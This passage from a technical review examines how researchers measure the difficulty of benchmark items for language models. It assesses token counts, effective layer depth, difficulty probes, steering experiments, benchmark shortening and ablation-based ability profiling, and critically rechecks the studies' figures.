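Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, shows that models can write longer reasoning both on harder puzzles and when they fail. In a set of visual puzzles called H-ARC, those that took people longer also drew longer reasoning from the models, though the correlations were fairly weak, between 0.16 and 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent longer than those who failed, but models that failed had written more than those that succeeded. Apparently some people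 gave up early, while the models kept going without solving the puzzle.

Each model attempted each puzzle once, so this comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, not between successful and failed attempts by one model. On a test of relational reasoning, the models' successful attempts were longer than failed ones when Wang analysed them separately, but shorter when Wang fitted them together with the human data. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, too few to show which result is right.

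Response length matters most for questions that a model sometimes gets right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same question. On questions the model sometimes got right, accuracy peaked near or slightly below that average and fell for much shorter or longer responses. The model was nearly always right on easy questions and nearly always wrong on the hardest ones, regardless of response length.

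The token count of a single response therefore depends on both the difficulty of the question and how that particular attempt went. This complicates Jo and Wilson's suggestion that reasoning tokens could replace response times in AI testing. An evaluator could average the count over many attempts at each item and adjust for prompt length to get a reasonable measure of how much a model writes about the item. The deep-thinking ratio would need the same treatment before anyone used it to compare items, and neither number would measure how many layers an item needs.

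### Effective depth

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for the layers that contribute new computation, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The number of such layers has become known as a model's effective depth.

In one set of experiments, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer by passing its input on unchanged, then measured how much this changed the contributions of later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens, though it still affected the token the model was predicting at the time. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next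 token.

To compare easy and hard questions, they reduced these effects to a single depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

where $e_l$ is how much skipping layer $l$ affects later computation. For example, if only layers 10, 20 and 30 mattered, with importances of 2, 1 and 1, the score would be 17.5. If a harder question changed the importances to 1, 1 and 2, the score would rise to 22.5.

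Csordás and colleagues computed the score for each difficulty level of MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and for questions in the MQuAKE dataset that chain different numbers of facts together, as the Oslo question chains two. The score stayed about the same across levels in both datasets. They used 20 random examples at each level, which is enough to notice a large shift, but they could have missed a shift of a layer or two.

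They also checked whether later steps in a calculation happen in later layers. For each token in a sum, they replaced its hidden state at a given layer with an uninformative average and measured how late in the model this still affected the answer. If the model had worked through the sum in order, the numbers needed for the last step should have affected the answer until later layers than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers stopped mattering at the same point, about halfway through the model.

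Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, including versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared three benchmarks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a short text, GSM8K, and the 2024 AIME. They used three methods to find where the effective layers end. The first finds the layer where the model switches from erasing features in its hidden state to strengthening them, based on the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the state it adds to. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the final five.

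The results for the largest base model and the smallest distilled one give a fair idea of the range. The layers are numbered from 0, and the models have 64 and 28 layers:

| Model and measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, lens divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cosine similarity | 17 | 16 | 17 |
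| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, lens divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, top-five overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more layers for harder problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the cosine measure is three layers higher on mathematics than on HellaSwag, but both lens measures are slightly lower, so the results do not consistently contradict this conclusion. For the three 14-billion-parameter models, the cosine measure is three to five layers higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but it rises no further on AIME, which is far harder. The increase may therefore reflect some difference between mathematics and everyday text that has little to do with difficulty.

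The figure of 1 in the table is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single entry. It would mean that a model stopped doing new work almost immediately on GSM8K but used most of its layers on the other two benchmarks. Hu and colleagues admit that their metrics, especially the two based on the lens, "exhibit some instability".

### Family stories with a known number of steps

A more convincing test would change the number of reasoning steps and as little else as possible. Curth and colleagues did this with short stories about family relationships. In a two-step story, Rosa might have a son called Leo, who has a sister called Mia, and the model would have to complete "Therefore, Mia is Rosa's" with "daughter". The longest stories in the main test had ten steps. Every answer was a single token, which limited the model to one forward pass.

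The team tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories of each length. In most of the smaller models, correct answers first appeared in the logit lens at the same layer whatever the length of the story, and accuracy was poor throughout. But in some larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning), correct answers for the shorter stories first appeared several layers earlier than those for the longer ones.

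The lens also showed that Phi-4-Reasoning's top prediction was right for up to 50% of the ten-step stories at an intermediate layer, but for only 10% at the final layer. The final prediction was often a blank line for filling in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the model's later training led it to expect a different prompt format. A benchmark that scored only the final output would record a failure of reasoning even when the right word had been the top prediction a few layers earlier.

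The lens shows when an answer becomes readable but not when the model gathers the information for it. To find that out, Curth and colleagues used causal patching. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and ran the model on both versions. Then they reran the changed version, replacing a single token's hidden state at one layer with the corresponding state from the original story. If the model went back to its original answer, the inserted state must have contained the information that distinguished the two stories.

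They scored each patch by how far it restored the original answer:

$$\text{recovery} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right\}$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the new one. If $\Delta$ is 4 on the original story, −2 on the changed story and 1 after the patch, recovery is 3/6, or half.

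Patching in different places shows where the information is at each layer. If replacing the changed word's state at layer 10 restores the answer, later tokens either have not yet received information about that word or will still get it directly from the word's position in later layers. If replacing the last token's state at layer 25 restores the answer, all the information about the changed word that is needed for the answer has already reached the end of the prompt. The model moves and combines information in the layers between these two points.

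With longer stories, pretrained models generally began this process at earlier layers. Settling depth measures a different kind of extra depth, in which the model finishes later. However, each additional step also adds a sentence to the prompt, so the models may have started earlier because they had more text to combine, whether or not they were reasoning through it.

Finetuning, or further training on a particular task, made the pattern clearer. Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories in two ways. The lighter method changed only the attention weights, which move information between tokens, and preserved the models' general language ability. These models used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but their answers became readable at the same depth regardless of story length. With the heavier method, which changed all the weights, answers about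 longer stories also became readable only at later layers, most clearly in the larger models.

The heavier training destroyed the models' ability to produce ordinary text and made them worse on stories longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that longer stories may be harder because a model that already uses all its layers for ten steps has none left for an eleventh. Csordás and colleagues had similarly found that small models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while finetuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce that behaviour. A transformer can evidently learn to use more layers on harder inputs, but general pretraining gives it only a weak tendency to do so.

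### Why the studies disagree

One likely cause is averaging over tokens. Suppose a model writes a 300-token solution, and a harder problem makes five crucial tokens settle ten layers later. The average settling depth rises by only 5 × 10 / 300, or about 0.17 layers, which the other 295 tokens easily hide. Both earlier studies averaged over an answer's tokens when comparing tasks, which Curth and colleagues criticize.

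There is good evidence that some tokens need more layers than others. Gupta and colleagues found that models predict function words and punctuation at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When a fact takes several tokens to state, the first token needs the most layers. If the answer is "New York City", for example, the model would need more layers to predict "New" than to predict "York" or "City" after it. A benchmark with long answers would therefore seem to need fewer layers than one with short answers, even if both required the same facts.

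Chains of thought make the averaging worse. A harder problem may lead a model to write more steps, each about as easy as those for an easier problem. Total computation goes up, but the depth per token stays the same or falls, as it did when Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level. Hu and colleagues found no increase in effective depth in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and attribute those models' better reasoning to longer sequences.

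The tasks also differ in what makes them hard. MATH levels are the dataset's own ratings, and a problem may be rated high because it needs an unusual idea rather than a long calculation. HellaSwag and AIME differ in subject, vocabulary and length as well as difficulty. Neither comparison isolates the number of steps a model has to take, so neither can rule out that extra steps use extra layers. The family stories come much closer to isolating it, but they are a narrow task, and results from questions about family relationships may not hold for other subjects, such as viruses.

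Finally, the teams measured different things. The depth score in Csordás and colleagues' comparison measures a layer's influence on later tokens, so a late layer that does essential work only on the answer token adds almost nothing to the score. Curth and colleagues looked only at the answer token. A model could well use more layers to settle a hard answer without passing that extra work on to later tokens, in which case both teams would be right. I therefore think the evidence supports a weaker claim than either team's headline. Current methods have not found a general increase in depth with difficulty, but some models do use their layers differently when one answer requires more steps.

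### Depth profiles differ between models

Even a reliable link between difficulty and depth within one model would not provide a common scale across models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Yuan-Chao Hu, 2026) measured the layer at which tokens settle in six open models responding to the same nine prompts. Under its definition, which is stricter than that of Chen and colleagues, a token settles at the earliest layer from which the lens's top prediction always matches the final one.

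In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, 33% of tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers, compared with 85% in GPT-OSS-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way up. A token that settles three-quarters of the way up would therefore be late for Llama but early for GPT-OSS-20B. Comparing raw layer numbers would be even worse, because Llama has 32 layers and GPT-OSS-20B has 24.

Some of the gap may come from what the models wrote. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the Llama model fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, and repeated text is easy to predict. Another part may come from the lens. Curth and colleagues found that family words became readable at different depths in different model families, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, even though the architectures are similar. A late settling depth can therefore mean that a model is still computing its answer,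 or just that the answer is in a form the lens can't read until near the end.

The results also depend on how settling is defined. By Hu's definition, more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's tokens settled in the last 15% of the layers. Chen and colleagues use the same region to identify deep-thinking tokens, but these made up only 14% and 19% of the two GPT-OSS-120B responses they print. The models and texts differ, but Chen and colleagues also count a token as settled at the first near match, which will naturally come earlier than the point Hu uses, where the top token stops changing.

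On multiple-choice benchmarks, a model uses some of its layers to handle the answer format. Gupta and colleagues found that on MMLU, Pythia-6.9B first moved the letters A to D to the top of its predictions, usually within the first half of its layers, and then switched between them in the rest. They confirmed this by taking a hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserting it while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late one. The layer at which the model settles on "B" therefore depends on choosing a letter as well as on finding the fact.

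The scoring method can also change which layers appear to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from two 8-billion-parameter models and retested them on MMLU. When they scored the models by the probabilities assigned to the options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The questions were the same, so an evaluator who reports how many layers a benchmark uses should also report how the models had to answer.

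## Do a model's hidden states show how hard a question is?

To count the layers a model uses, researchers follow an answer as it forms. They have also looked for signs of difficulty earlier, in the model's hidden states after it has read a question but before it writes anything. If these states revealed an item's internal difficulty, an evaluator could sort a whole benchmark with one forward pass per item.

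A model's hidden states predict quite well which problems people find hard, but less well which problems the model will get wrong. Neither prediction measures how much processing a problem takes.

### Training a difficulty probe

A probe is a simple model that learns to predict some property from hidden states. To build one for difficulty, a researcher needs questions that already have difficulty ratings. The language model reads each question, and the researcher records its hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token. This is usually one of the last tokens of the prompt, such as the marker that opens the model's reply, because the state there can draw on the whole question. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

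$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ closest to the ratings $y_i$, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty is necessary because each hidden state of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model contains 8,192 numbers, while the training set may have only 500 questions. Without the penalty, the probe could match every rating in the training set and still be useless on new questions. For the same reason, researchers score the probe on questions left out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the questions into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

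The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the probe's ordering of the questions with the true one. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $d_i$ is the gap between a question's two ranks. If a probe orders five questions correctly except for swapping the easiest two and the hardest two, the squared gaps add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

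A high correlation may only mean that difficulty can be predicted from a question's wording. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found that "compute" tends to appear in problems with short predicted solutions and "least" in those with long ones. Researchers therefore compare the probe with baselines that use only the text, such as the question's length or TF-IDF, which counts how often each word appears in a question and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

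### Human difficulty and the model's own success

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 open models to predict problems' difficulty ratings. The ratings for AMC problems, which come from American school mathematics competitions, are based on an IRT analysis of students' answers. The ratings for problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, are based on contestants' results. The GSM8K ratings are based on language models' answers, so they measure statistical difficulty. The best probes' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K.

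Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models. However, the two mathematics sets contain different problems, not just ratings from different sources. GSM8K's grade-school problems probably vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank. The study also had no text baseline. It chose the best layer and token for each model by cross-validation score and then reported those same scores, which makes the results look slightly better than they are.

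A later study removed most of these problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. They measured a model's own success as the share of its attempts that were correct, using 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. They chose the layer and token on separate validation problems and then tested each probe once, on 2,975 others. The correlations were:

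| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

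The probes for human difficulty beat TF-IDF by only 0.09 to 0.15, so most of what they predict is available from the words alone, without any language model. Question length did much worse, with a score of 0.15.

A stronger text baseline might close the gap. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for predicting whether answers are correct. It uses AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A probe reached 0.758, while a baseline using only surface features reached 0.515, barely better than guessing. But a separate language model that had learned to predict correctness from the visible text reached 0.770. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline built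 from the prompt.

The table also shows that the probe's predictions of success got worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, with its score falling from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that extended reasoning makes success harder to read from hidden states. But the TF-IDF score fell by almost as much, from 0.42 to 0.25, even though the questions were identical at every reasoning level. The probe's lead over TF-IDF changed little, from 0.16 to 0.19 to 0.15. It seems more likely that the model's remaining failures became harder to predict from the question by any method.

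Five attempts also give only a rough estimate of success. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will get all five attempts right about a third of the time, and three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. This noise lowers the correlation between human difficulty and success, but it can't be the only reason the correlation is imperfect, because the Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem and their correlation was still only 0.64.

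### Why the two kinds of difficulty come apart

Students and models fail for different reasons. Most students may fail a competition problem because it requires checking forty cases, while a model that can write thousands of tokens checks them all and gets the answer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level rose, the correlation between how hard problems were for humans and how hard the probe estimated they were for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

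The length of the model's reasoning followed human difficulty more closely at higher levels. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the model spent extra tokens even on hard problems it could solve reliably, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the model is likely to fail.

Human difficulty may also be easier to decode because models' training data contains information about it. Problems on AMC exams run roughly from easy to hard, and people discuss them online. A model that recognizes a problem as one of the last on its exam has information about how hard students find it, even if the model can't solve it.

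No single signal in a model's hidden states seems to predict success on every kind of question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) averaged a model's hidden states separately over trivia questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong, then used the difference between the averages as a direction for predicting success. The direction also worked for questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won an Olympic event. It beat the best baseline by 10 to 22 AUROC points on the birth-year questions, but was close to guessing on the math problems in GSM8K.

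Probes trained on mathematics problems can still predict a model's success in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.84 with such probes for one small model. But a probe trained on recall questions cannot be relied on for questions that need calculation, so an evaluator whose benchmark mixes the two would have to validate the probe on each kind separately.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

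A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the answer. To test for this, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the model behaves differently.

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for encoding difficulty. Attention heads are the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a probe to predict human difficulty ratings, from 3 to 9, of mathematics problems. They then tested each head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by zeroing all the others and checking the probe's prediction. Four heads responded most to easy problems and four others to hard ones. When the researchers cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth and doubled that of the "hard" ones, the average predicted rating of level-3 problems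 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The reverse change lowered it to 1.6.

This test is partly circular, because the same probe selected the heads and measured the result. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated it with a new probe and separate data. In the Qwen model, the change meant to raise predicted difficulty now lowered it slightly. The change meant to lower it lowered it by 0.135, but the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. Results were better for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and mixed for a Llama model. The study describes the Qwen heads in the most detail, but these results don't clearly show that the model represents difficulty there.

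The probe's correlation with human ratings also fell under stricter controls. In the Qwen model, it dropped from 0.846 to 0.100 after Lee and colleagues removed the effects of prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token. It fell less in the other two models, to 0.427 and 0.291.

Steering is a more direct test, in which the researcher adds a direction associated with difficulty to the model's hidden states and lets it answer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a model's average hidden states on hard and easy MATH problems as this direction. Adding it made models reason longer, while subtracting it made them reason less and generally lowered their accuracy. Moderate steering raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.4% to 55.0%, but every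 model gained less than one percentage point on MATH-500.

Ishraq and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3.5-4B. Their probe predicted how long the model would reason, with a correlation of 0.79 on unseen problems. They then shifted the hidden states at layer 15 up or down along the probe's direction. Later layers changed enough that reasoning should have been 30% to 45% longer after the upward shift than after the downward one. The actual difference was 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about −9% to +12%.

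The methods differ enough that both results could be right. Sheng and colleagues moved the states along the line between typical easy and typical hard problems. Ishraq and colleagues used the direction given by the weights that best predicted length, but a direction that predicts length well may not affect what the model does. Their experiment also tested only one layer and one size of push. Sheng and colleagues also found that their direction changes the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. The direction may therefore be a signal to keep writing that is stronger on hard problems, rather than an estimate of difficulty that the model uses.

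Lugoloobi and Russell's steering experiment adds to the doubt. Steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" shortened its responses, as in Sheng and colleagues' models, but made the model more accurate. Without steering, this small model sometimes repeated one word until it reached the length limit, so part of the gain may come from stopping this repetition. There is decent evidence that directions related to difficulty can change a model's behaviour, but little evidence that models use a difficulty rating to decide how to answer.

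### A difficulty rating is not a measure of processing

Even if the model did use the rating, it would not show how much work an item needs. In Lugoloobi and Russell's study, ratings read from the hidden states of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with human difficulty on AMC problems, compared with 0.87 for a model with 72 billion. The small model surely can't carry out most of the reasoning these problems require. Its hidden states can still reflect how hard they are, much as a student can tell that an exam question is hard without knowing how to start.

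The probe is also limited because it reads the hidden states before the model writes its first reasoning token, so it can at best predict the work that follows. Settling depth and token counts have their own problems, but they are measured from the processing itself.

A single rating can also hide different demands, such as those of the Bishkek and Oslo questions. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each planning problem two difficulty scores, which they estimated from models' responses. One concerns the immediate effects of actions, and the other concerns which situations are reachable. They trained probes to predict both scores and tested them on types of task absent from the training data. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the average squared error was 2.72, compared with 3.81 for a baseline that used surface features and 4.24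 for probes trained on shuffled scores. The errors are still large, but the result suggests that hidden states can help separate kinds of difficulty, which is more useful for construct validity than a single rating.

### Shortening benchmarks with hidden states

If hidden states contain information about questions, they should help evaluators choose a few that stand in for a whole benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, tested this with a method called RepCore. Ten source models answer every question, and RepCore records each model's hidden state at the last token of its answer. A small neural network, trained to predict whether each answer is correct, converts these states into lists of 32 numbers. RepCore averages the lists across models, groups questions whose lists are similar, and picks the most typical question from each group. A new model then answers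 only those questions, and a simple regression estimates its score on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the estimates reproduced the ranking of models on the full benchmark. The main comparisons were a random choice of items and an IRT method that uses only right and wrong answers:

| Method | GSM8K, 10 items | GSM8K, 20 items | GSM8K, 50 items | Average of five benchmarks, 100 items |
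|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.702 | 0.815 | 0.917 | 0.947 |
| IRT | 0.750 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.951 |
| RepCore | 0.763 | 0.872 | 0.938 | 0.954 |

The advantage is clear with 20 items but almost disappears with 100. The hidden states themselves contribute only a little. When Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the items by the source models' right and wrong answers, and kept everything else the same, the average correlation with 30 items fell from 0.868 to 0.850.

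The 32-number lists add information about more than difficulty. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the main axis of the lists correlated with item difficulty at about 0.46. But even among items of similar difficulty, the lists separated different types of task, with an effect size of about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator could group items by their lists to find ones that deserve a closer look, although items with similar lists may still require different processing.

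Zhang and colleagues judge a short version of the benchmark by how well it reproduces the full score, so their method cannot establish whether the full benchmark was valid. If models earn part of the full score through memorized answers or clues in the options, they will earn part of their score on a successful short version the same way.

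## Can removing parts of a model show which abilities a benchmark uses?

In ablation, researchers remove or zero some of a model's parameters and see what gets worse. Like causal patching, ablation intervenes in the model, whereas a probe only reads its hidden states. If zeroing the parameters a model uses for arithmetic lowers its benchmark score, the model was presumably doing arithmetic to answer some of the items.

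*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) used ablation to check which abilities ten well-known benchmarks depend on. It found that most draw on several abilities, and not always the expected ones. But it reports no comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a benchmark needs a particular ability or whether almost any damage to the model would lower the score.

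### Ten abilities and ten damaged models

Kim and colleagues took their ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. For each ability, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option diagnostic questions. A typical quantitative question is how many apples Alice has if she starts with five, gives two away and buys three more. One analogical reasoning question is what relates to truth as dark relates to light.

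The team then looked for the parameters that matter most for each set of questions. They finetuned the model on the set, used this training only to measure gradients, and threw the finetuned version away. The importance of parameter $\theta_j$ for ability $a$ is

$$I_j^a \approx \left|\frac{\partial L(D_a, \theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

where $L$ is the model's error on the diagnostic set $D_a$. The gradient measures how fast the error changes as the parameter moves, so multiplying it by the parameter's value estimates how much the error would change if the parameter went to zero. A parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has an importance of 0.01. The estimate treats each parameter separately, though the experiment zeroes a great many at once.

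For each ability, Kim and colleagues zeroed the top 1.024% of the parameters in the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. This is about 58 million parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study. Zeroing smaller fractions gave no clear signal. Zeroing attention weights as well did far too much damage. For the quantitative ability, it reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 9%.

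### The Ability Impact Score

Each damaged model then took the benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the original model's above-chance performance that disappears with the ability:

$$\text{Ability Impact Score} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - c}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the model's accuracy on the benchmark before and after the ablation, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance, and a negative score means it improved.

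Removing quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 0.773 to 0.742. Chance accuracy is 0 because the model has to write out a number, so the score is 0.031 / 0.773, or about 0.04. On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with short written answers, accuracy fell from 0.179 to 0.136, which gives a score of 0.043 / 0.179, or about 0.24. By this measure, quantitative reasoning matters about six times as much to NQ-Open as to GSM8K.

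Most of that gap comes from the denominator, because the model initially answered so few NQ-Open questions correctly that each percentage point lost there counts more than four times as much. The drops themselves were 3.1 and 4.3 points. Kim and colleagues' full table of scores also has different values for the same two cases, 0.060 and 0.070, with NQ-Open still slightly higher, but those values can't follow from these accuracies.

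Even a small lead for the trivia test is odd. Some factual questions ask for dates and quantities, so answering them may involve handling numbers. Calculation and recall may also both be easy to disrupt. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that the same intervention damaged both. They wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from reciting memorized text, so they removed directions in its weights along which small changes barely affect its average error. Each of these directions tends to matter for only a few inputs.

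The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on factual questions that came with a source text. But it kept only 74% to 86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy tests. An ablation aimed at arithmetic could therefore hurt a trivia test that involves no arithmetic, because arithmetic and factual recall both rely on narrow, fragile parts of the network. The model and method differ from those of Kim and colleagues, so this is only a possible explanation of their result.

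### Profiles that don't match the labels

Four columns of the table for Llama 3.1 8B give an idea of what the profiles look like:

| Ability removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | CommonsenseQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| Contextual recall | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
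| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.094 |

LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depends most on temporal and causal reasoning, while deduction ranks fifth. On CommonsenseQA, commonsense reasoning ties for last. Kim and colleagues conclude that a label like "logic" doesn't adequately describe what a benchmark measures.

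The same figures could equally indicate a problem with the method. Spatial reasoning has the highest score on NQ-Open, slightly above long-term knowledge, although trivia questions probably depend more on facts than on spatial reasoning. The scores are also small, and outside the two programming benchmarks no ability accounts for as much as a tenth of the model's above-chance performance. Modest unrelated damage could therefore reorder a benchmark's whole ranking of abilities.

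Kim and colleagues also report that some ablations improve performance. They put the gains on LogiQA at one to two percentage points and suggest that outside knowledge makes the model more likely to choose plausible wrong options. Their table implies smaller gains. On a four-option test the score's denominator can't exceed 0.75, so a score of −0.0098 means an improvement of at most 0.74 percentage points. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of what pronouns refer to, the lowest score is −0.0016, which means an improvement of at most 0.08 points. Differences this small are weak evidence that an ability lowers performance.

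### The experts and the other two models

To check the diagnostic questions, Kim and colleagues asked ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, to label 50 items each with one of the ten abilities. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities. This is good evidence that people see the questions as tests of the intended abilities, but it doesn't show that a model uses those abilities to answer them. If a model picks answers from the wording of the options, the importance scores would be high for the wrong parameters.

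Some of the questions may also be flawed. In the sample item that Kim and colleagues gave o4-mini for semantic relationships, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher. The item asks who Alice is to Charlie, and the answer key lists "His grandmother", although "Not related" is one of the options.

Kim and colleagues repeated the profiling with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and compared the profiles, using one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the similarity measure. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. They interpret the profiles as broadly consistent because every value is above 0.5.

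But 0.5 is a very low bar for this measure. Suppose one model's ten scores are in the proportions 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 and another model's are reversed, so that the most important ability for one is the least important for the other. With each profile scaled to add up to 1, the formula gives a similarity of about 0.64. An average of 0.64 could therefore come from profiles that rank the abilities in opposite orders.

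### Damage to shared parameters

The most serious objection is that the parameters for one ability may also serve others. Kim and colleagues reply that human abilities overlap too. They require only that each diagnostic set be linked most strongly to its own ability, and they argue that some overlap helps to reveal the mixture of skills a benchmark rewards. This standard is reasonable, and one could check whether it is met by giving all ten diagnostic sets to each damaged model and seeing whether its score falls most on the set for the ability that was targeted.

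*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the overlap can be large, using five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team scored each parameter by its size times the strength of its input on GSM8K problems. Removing the top-scoring parameters destroyed the models' abilities in mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The team then spared any parameter that also ranked highly on a non-mathematical task. Removing the remaining top-scoring parameters still destroyed mathematical ability, but harmed other tasks about as much as removing random parameters did.

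So an ablation can be fairly specific, but picking the most important parameters, as Kim and colleagues did, may not be enough to make it so. Sparing the shared parameters also has a drawback, because solving a word problem requires reading it, and a profile of GSM8K that leaves out reading would be incomplete.

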